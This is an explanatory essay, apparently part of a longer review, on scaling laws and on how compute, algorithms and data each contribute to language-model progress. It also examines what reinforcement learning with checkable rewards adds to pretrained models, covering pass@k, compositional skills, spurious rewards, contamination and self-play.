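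In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested how far scaling laws can predict performance. They trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and calculated Elo ratings by having pairs of agents play the same levels and counting the higher score as a win. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by 241 Elo in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Predictions for runs with a hundred times more compute than any in the fit were about 80 Elo too high in both games. Average scores were much harder to predict than Elo, so whether a simple law seems to hold depends partly on the measure.

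The largest Craftax run scored 54.0% of the maximum, compared with 20.6% for the best published result. It used a fairly simple learning algorithm, which fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson, but it also learned from 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier system learned from 4 billion.

Craftax was also an exception to the rule that larger compute budgets favor larger networks. The larger of two networks was ahead at $10^{14}$ operations, behind at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and ahead again at $10^{15}$. In between, the agents learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting enemies outside it, which was no longer necessary. Zheng and colleagues think the smaller network did better at that stage because replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law can hold for every task. For language models,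 *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves predicted mathematics results reliably only up to about twice the compute used in the fit, and predicted coding and planning results less well.

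## Compute, algorithms and data in the progress of language models

Language models raise the same question as AlphaZero, because their basic training method is also generic and has hardly changed while their abilities have grown enormously. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model reads text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of $n$ tokens, training lowers the average loss

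$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The loss on a token is about 3.0 if the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.05, and about 0.7 if it gives 0.5. Researchers often report *perplexity*, which is $e^L$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

This objective contains nothing specific to arithmetic, law or programming. Researchers trained small recurrent networks on it in 2012, and developers still use it to pretrain far larger models. Training compute for the leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Developers have also changed the network designs, the optimisers and the training text. Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn mostly from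 what people have written, so more compute doesn't automatically provide more data.

### The first large accounting

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the growth-accounting formula given earlier and compared how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

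Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, which is a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year. Their range for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months in the first version of the paper and 2 to 22 months in the published version. The wider range corresponds to a factor of between 1.5 and 64 a year.

Extrapolating the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about 42% of the combined growth and compute for 58%.

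Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in the models' predictions. The first two columns below count as compute, because training a larger network or training on more text takes more calculation:

| Progress from | To | Larger networks | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
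| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

The share of progress attributed to algorithms ranges from 44% down to 7%, depending on which two models are compared. Ho and colleagues summarise their results as 60–95% of progress from compute and 5–40% from algorithms. They think the share from algorithms fell over time because spending on compute sped up, rather than because innovation slowed.

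The last column is also hard to interpret because it includes improvements in the quality of the text. The fit attributes almost no improvement to better use of parameters, but small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse this result, as Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation too. No two models in the data differ in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. When Ho and colleagues directly compared models with similar perplexities, the compute needed halved every 12 months in one group and every 17 months in another, which is slower than the main estimate. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho reports the economist Parker Whitfill's objection that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times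 lower, and concedes that this may be a devastating criticism.

### Testing the innovations one by one

If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to list the changes responsible and measure them. Gundlach and colleagues tried this in the small-model experiments described earlier, where all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. They then added estimates from other research for three things they hadn't tested:

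- *mixture-of-experts* networks, which use only part of their weights for each token (a factor of 2);
- better training data (a factor of 3);
- better ways of splitting text into tokens (a factor of 1.6).

This brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

They looked for the missing gains at larger scales. The curves they fitted to LSTMs and transformers had different slopes, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To check whether later improvements had the same effect, they built a transformer without four changes made since 2017. Its curve had almost the same slope as the modern transformer's, so those four changes together help about equally at every scale they tested.

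The second change whose benefit grows with scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger networks. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after the model Chinchilla. The two rules agree at small compute budgets but diverge as budgets grow, so following the older one becomes increasingly wasteful.

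Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Older rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct. They say this leaves a 6.5-fold gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold, but that estimate starts in 2014 and theirs starts in 2012. At 2.8-fold a year, eleven years would give a gain of about 90,000-fold, and the gap would be closer to 28-fold.

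The figure of 352 is the least certain number in the table, because the LSTM runs used fewer than $10^{17}$ operations and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two large changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older rule for network size.

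### Curves with different slopes

A simple example shows how much depends on the slopes. Suppose that two network designs have these invented scores when trained with compute $C$:

$$\text{old design: } S = 10\log_{10} C, \qquad \text{new design: } S = 15\log_{10} C.$$

| Compute | Old design's score | New design's score | Compute the old design needs to match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
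| 10,000 | 40 | 60 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 90 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

Because the lines are not parallel, testing the new design at one scale is not enough. A laboratory that tested it only at the smallest scale would conclude that it was ten times as efficient, and that estimate would be wrong by a factor of 100 at the largest scale.

Now suppose the laboratory goes from the old design with 100 units of compute to the new design with 1,000,000, and its score rises from 20 to 90. More compute alone would have added 40 points and the new design alone 10, so the other 20 come from the interaction between the two. A Shapley calculation splits the interaction equally, which gives compute 50 points and the design 20.

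The example also shows why the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose the laboratory adopts the new design once, invents nothing afterwards, and uses 100 times as much compute each year. Its efficiency gain over the old design goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which looks like tenfold algorithmic progress every year, while its gain over the new design is always 1. For the same reason, Gundlach and colleagues find progress of 63% a year relative to LSTMs but 0% relative to ordinary transformers.

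This effect is smaller for a company that updates its reference often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute doesn't grow much in that time, so they would credit new algorithms with few of the gains from scaling.

Other advantages shrink with scale. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues described earlier, new optimisers lost some of their lead over AdamW as scale increased. They list eight earlier papers that claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW and one that claimed a threefold speedup. Much of the claimed advantage disappeared when they tuned all eleven optimisers in their comparison, including AdamW, by changing one setting at a time until no further change helped.

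Some of the newer optimizers' claimed advantage over AdamW was real, as the fastest were about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to about half a billion parameters. AdamW scales the update to each weight separately, while these optimizers treat each matrix of weights as a whole. The best of them depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best with smaller amounts, but Soap and Kron did better when the models trained on eight times the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Semenov and colleagues ranked two AdamW variants above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because Semenov's group used smaller batches, which suited its smaller number of chips.

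These results are a warning against estimating algorithmic progress from the speedups that papers report for their own methods.

### Other measures of progress

Perplexity on Wikipedia is a narrow measure, so researchers have also tried broader ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks by giving each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. The predicted score is

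$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can then share one scale, as long as enough other models link their tests.

One way to separate the effects of compute and algorithms uses three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a recipe but differ in compute, so comparing them shows how much capability compute adds. Any further improvement in the leading models counts as algorithmic progress, which includes better data. On average, this method estimates that a given capability needs about 6 times less compute each year. The first two generations give estimates of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, because extra compute seemed to help those models less and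 the method therefore attributed more of the overall progress to algorithms. Including the uncertainty in each fit, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

Other estimates measure different things again:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running a model. Among models with downloadable weights, and after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about threefold a year.
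- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. Its figure of 60 is a weighted average, with weights that its author chose by judgement.
- Ho's own guess for all stages of training, in the Epoch AI article, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

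| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training to a given loss, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given perplexity | 2.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model with a given benchmark score | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given combined capability | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Training to a given capability, all stages (a guess) | 10 |
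| MIRI | The least compute-intensive way to reach a given capability | 60 |

The second and third rows nearly agree, but that isn't strong confirmation of either, because the cost of training a model and the cost of running it can move in opposite directions. For example, a smaller model that trains for longer can cost more to train and less to run.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of this reduction to compute and 44% to algorithms.

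The yearly reduction is 0.083 in logarithmic terms. A tenfold increase in compute goes with a reduction of 0.061, and compute grew about sixfold a year, so compute explains about 0.048 of the yearly reduction. The remaining 0.035 counts as algorithmic progress, which here also includes better data and people learning to use the models. These rounded figures give 58% for compute and 42% for algorithmic progress, the split in the paper's conclusion.

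The split is very uncertain. The effect of compute was not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.31$), so the data are compatible with a much larger or smaller share for compute. That estimate also appears to come from an analysis that left out the models' release dates. Models with more compute tend to be newer and to have better algorithms, so the estimate may attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute.

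The split applies only to speed. On analytical tasks, the models' own answers improved by about half a point on a seven-point scale with each tenfold increase in compute, but the work that people produced with the models' help did not improve.

### How much of the progress is better data

Almost all these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data may account for most of that progress. His main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

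Millidge compares this to coaching a student for an exam. Llama 2 may still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't include any. If he is right, some of the measured progress comes from training data that more closely matches the tests. He admits that his case rests on experience rather than detailed measurements. To settle the question, he suggests training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute.

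For an experiment of this kind, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, a set of pages linked on Reddit, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a much larger set filtered by a trained classifier. They trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget and some at others, up to $10^{19}$ operations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would have been an unfair measure because some texts are easier to predict than others.

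At the largest budget, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the combined gain came from data and one-third from recipes.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains seem to overlap substantially. Patel and Han report that changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 for the recipe and 12 for the data gives 44. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, the new recipe adds a factor of only about $15/12 = 1.25$ once the new data is in place, and the new data adds a factor of about 4 once the new recipe is in place. Data still contributes more, but the 3.7 would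 overstate what the recipe adds to a model that already has good data.

The choice of test also matters. Training on The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the 2019 web pages. Patel and Han think this is because the test questions are mostly about ordinary English text. The collections might have ranked differently on a test of programming.

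This result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer was the largest single source of progress. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison begins after that change. Both studies found that later changes to the model brought fairly small gains in small models.

Patel and Han are cautious about applying their result to the largest models. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. In addition, many changes to training recipes mainly keep very large runs from failing. A large run might be impossible without them, but they save no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway, so a compute-equivalent gain measured at small scale does not include this benefit.

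Distillation complicates the accounting further, because another model's computation goes into producing the training data. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the earlier model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so the apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency is overstated. Distillation saves a great deal of compute for developers who are catching up, but someone has to train the stronger model first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled for this reason. Developers don't always disclose distillation, so nobody can say how much of the measured progress it explains.

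### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published perplexities for its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The perplexities changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

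The flat period may be partly an artefact of measurement. The company tested the models on a small amount of text, and during those years it changed how its models split text into tokens, which can change perplexity by itself. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Even if the figures are accurate, pretraining methods may have improved while perplexity stayed flat. If a model matched GPT-4's perplexity with a tenth of the compute, training would have become ten times as efficient with no change in perplexity. Separating the contributions of compute, algorithms and data would also require each model's training compute and a way to distinguish the effects of better algorithms from those of better text.

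## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

If most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, as Mowshowitz concludes, much of it probably came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers use this method mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. It usually works like this:

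1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, scores solution $i$ by its *advantage*,

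$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each of them has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so all its skill at Go came from its training loop. Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a base model that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. Without that knowledge the method would hardly work, because a model that wrote random text would almost never reach a right answer and earn a reward. But the same knowledge makes it hard for researchers to tell whether a model that improves with training has learned something new or is making better use of what the base model had already learned.

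### Giving both models many attempts

One way to investigate this is to give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the number $c$ that are right. They then estimate

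$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average it over all the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ would all be wrong.

A base model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a pass@256 of $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. The table compares this problem with a much harder one, using invented success rates:

| | Success rate before training | After | Pass@256 before | After |
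|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 50% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Problem B | 0.01% | 2% | 2.5% | 99.4% |

Judged by pass@256, the model could already solve A and has newly learned to solve B, even though nearly all the improvement in its single-attempt success rate is on A. In both cases training made a rare success more common, and the line between old and new skills depends on the choice of $k$. With an astronomically large $k$, even random text would eventually include a correct solution.

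### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. It tests several model families on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

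These are the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training with GRPO. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and MATH-500 contains easier ones:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

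The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, produced pass@1 scores between 23.8% and 28.1% on Omni-MATH, and pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%.

A base model could also get a right answer by luck after bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass all the tests.

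They go further and conclude that the trained model's lines of reasoning all exist in the base model already. They found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this direct evidence is thin because they checked only 16 solutions to each of two problems. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, so the results don't set a limit on what bigger models can learn from longer training.

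*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. The result concerns 29 grade-school problems that the model solved after reinforcement learning but not before, when it always chose the most likely next token. When the model sampled its answers instead, still before reinforcement learning, it solved 23.5% of the problems on one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

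### Problems the model never solves

These results arise partly because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its solutions are wrong. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. In the invented example, a group of eight has a 15% chance of containing a right answer to problem A, but only a 0.08% chance for problem B. The model therefore rarely learns from the problems whose solution would count as a new skill.

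Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with three rounds of training. In each round, they found problems that the model barely solved or narrowly failed to solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain came from the teacher, whose solutions contained ideas the model hadn't found itself. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation from a stronger model improved results at every number of attempts they tested.

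### Learning to combine skills

Other researchers argue that Yue and colleagues chose tasks on which the base models already did too well. ProRL, which trains models for much longer, improved them on artificial reasoning tasks where their base versions were weak. Pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell as training continued, so longer training can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of tasks probably matters too.

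Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that the base model couldn't have seen. They invented 25 functions that change a string of text, and gave them meaningless names. A Llama model with 8 billion weights first learned what each function does. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row. They tested it on functions that it hadn't practised combining:

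| Training after the model learned the functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model learned to combine functions only when it was trained with reinforcement learning on problems that required combining them. It also improved from 1% to about 15% on chains of four functions. The skill carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, as long as the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

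This may explain why *OMEGA* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its models practised two mathematical skills separately and became good at both, but still mostly failed at problems that needed them together. Nothing in their training had rewarded combining the skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this explanation with more realistic problems, in which the answer to one mathematics question becomes part of the next. Training on pairs of linked questions raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three questions from 40% to 69%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

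### Controlling what the base model knows

Yuan and colleagues used invented functions, but their model had already been trained on a vast amount of unknown text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining a small model on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, each with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty and counted a solution as right only if every step was correct.

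On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. The improvement in pass@128 disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

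The experiments also varied how often the base model had seen a second type of story, such as one about a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning carried the arithmetic over to the new setting when simple examples of that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%. The same reinforcement learning run could therefore seem effective or ineffective depending on a small fraction of the pretraining data.

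Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found an even clearer interaction. Their problems used clock arithmetic with scrambled names for the numbers. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They taught three copies of a model different methods on short problems and then used reinforcement learning on longer ones:

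| Methods taught first | Accuracy on short problems, before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on longer problems, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | At least 95% |

The model that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random, and reinforcement learning taught it which one suited each problem. Neither of the other two models discovered the method it lacked. All three models had scored about the same before reinforcement learning, so those scores didn't predict how much each would gain.

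Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly selects among known strategies and improves them, rather than creating new ones. They count learning to chain more steps as an improvement to an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. Much of this disagreement is about words. In Yuan's experiment, a model that had learned the functions but hadn't practised combining them almost always failed on chains of three, and a model that had never learned the functions would have had nothing to combine. Success therefore depended on both learning the functions and practising combining them.

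Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make a stronger case that reinforcement learning produces new strategies in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They pretrained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct solutions helped only at first, much as in Yuan's experiment.

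### Random rewards

All these accounts assume that reinforcement learning works because the rewards identify right answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the correct rewards with worse ones, including rewards decided by the equivalent of a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved anyway. It had started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

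| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The same poor rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model had learned in pretraining to write Python code and predict its output, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and was right 61% of the time when it did and 28% of the time when it didn't. Reinforcement learning raised this share to over 90%, even with random rewards. If the share had risen to 95% and both success rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have gone up by about 10 points, nearly half of the gain from random rewards.

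Shao and colleagues also got a gain of 15 points without training, by making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points. But code doesn't explain all of the gains from training. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, rewarding the boxed format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the score on MATH-500.

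It is less clear how random rewards could push the model in any direction, since the average advantage is zero. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on each training step, which comes from PPO. They argue that clipping favours behaviour the model already tends to produce. When they removed it, runs no longer improved reliably and drifted up or down by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and warns that the Qwen model's starting score can change substantially with the wording of the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, reports evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that some other model families also improve.

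*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt can matter even when the reward carries no information. An OLMo model trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens reached very different accuracy depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings. The study suggests using random rewards to find out what a model can achieve without feedback on which answers are right.

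The model gained 21.4 points without any feedback about right answers, so correct rewards account for only 7.7 of the original 29.1 points on this test. This doesn't mean that correct rewards do little in general. With them, the model's use of code rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that it was also learning something else.

### Were the test problems in the training data?

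Another explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated this by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asking for the rest. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* then trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it couldn't have memorised. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed small, unstable gains or none with random rewards, and collapsed when training rewarded the opposite of the right answer. Shao and colleagues' own results show a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended. The weaker rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

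*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random and other uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This explanation and the one based on code could both be true, because a model may remember both a problem and a way of writing its solution. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

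Contamination also makes pass@k harder to interpret. If a base model has memorised an answer but rarely produces it, the answer may still appear in 256 attempts, and the model will seem able to solve a problem when it had only memorised the answer. The studies with invented functions and artificial arithmetic avoid this difficulty, but their tasks are much less like ordinary mathematics.

### Longer reasoning at test time

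Models trained on checkable answers also tend to write much longer solutions, so comparing them with the base model measures the combined effect of different weights and more computation per answer. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from this extra computation rather than from better performance at the same length.

One answer to Ord is that training may be what makes long reasoning useful. In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 20 with short answers and 25 with long ones, while the trained model scores 35 and 70. Longer reasoning accounts for 35 of the 50 points gained if training is added first, but only 5 if longer reasoning is added first. Dividing the credit in a real case requires all four scores.

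Researchers can isolate the effect of longer reasoning by running the same trained model at different reasoning lengths. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, which included a tournament among 27 language models. The models played four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, where memory helps less than in chess because the game is less familiar. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two levels of reasoning effort with the same weights, and it considered more moves and won more often at the higher level.

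The researchers also used another language model to convert 9,696 written reasoning traces into search trees. The players looked ahead only 1.8 moves on average, counting both sides' moves, compared with 4 to 6 for humans in earlier research. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for this.

Even when a model wrote out a long line of play, it seemed to make little use of it. A formula that judged only the position right after each candidate move predicted every model's choices better than one that used the whole tree. Removing paragraphs from the reasoning confirmed that shallow moves mattered more than deep ones. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, passes values from later positions back to the first move. In this game, longer reasoning seems to help mainly by letting the model consider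 more candidate moves, a bit like making more attempts at a problem. It may work differently in mathematics, where a later step often depends on an earlier one.

Language models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model's short answers may therefore be better because of pretraining, even if a comparison of visible reasoning suggests otherwise.

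### Self-play from a base model

Language models can also write their own practice problems. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two methods from 2025, train a model entirely on problems it generates itself. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to help a model solve one difficult programming problem at a time.

They started with Qwen3-8B and added two small sets of trainable weights, one for a proposer and one for a solver. The proposer sees the target problem and writes related exercises, each with a reference program. Running that program produces the right outputs for the tests, so the method needs a Python interpreter but no answer to the target problem. The solver earns a reward for passing the tests, and the proposer's reward is

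$$r = 1 - 2\,\bigl|\bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr|,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. An exercise that the solver gets right half the time earns 1, and one that it always or never solves earns 0. In Go, an equally strong opponent keeps the difficulty about right automatically, while here the proposer has to learn to do it.

The target problems came from a set published after the model's training data ended. Self-play increased the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points without a checker for the target problem. But Yoshiyama and colleagues had kept only problems that the base model solved at least once in 512 attempts and less than 70% of the time, so by the standard of pass@512 it could already solve all of them. The gains disappeared when the base model almost never found a right answer.

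This kind of self-play needs no new human examples, but it still relies on the human knowledge in the base model. The proposer can write programming problems only because Qwen3-8B learned what they look like in pretraining. To measure what self-play contributes without that knowledge, researchers would have to start from random weights, as Cowsik and colleagues did with their program-writing networks. Those networks are still far from solving competition problems.
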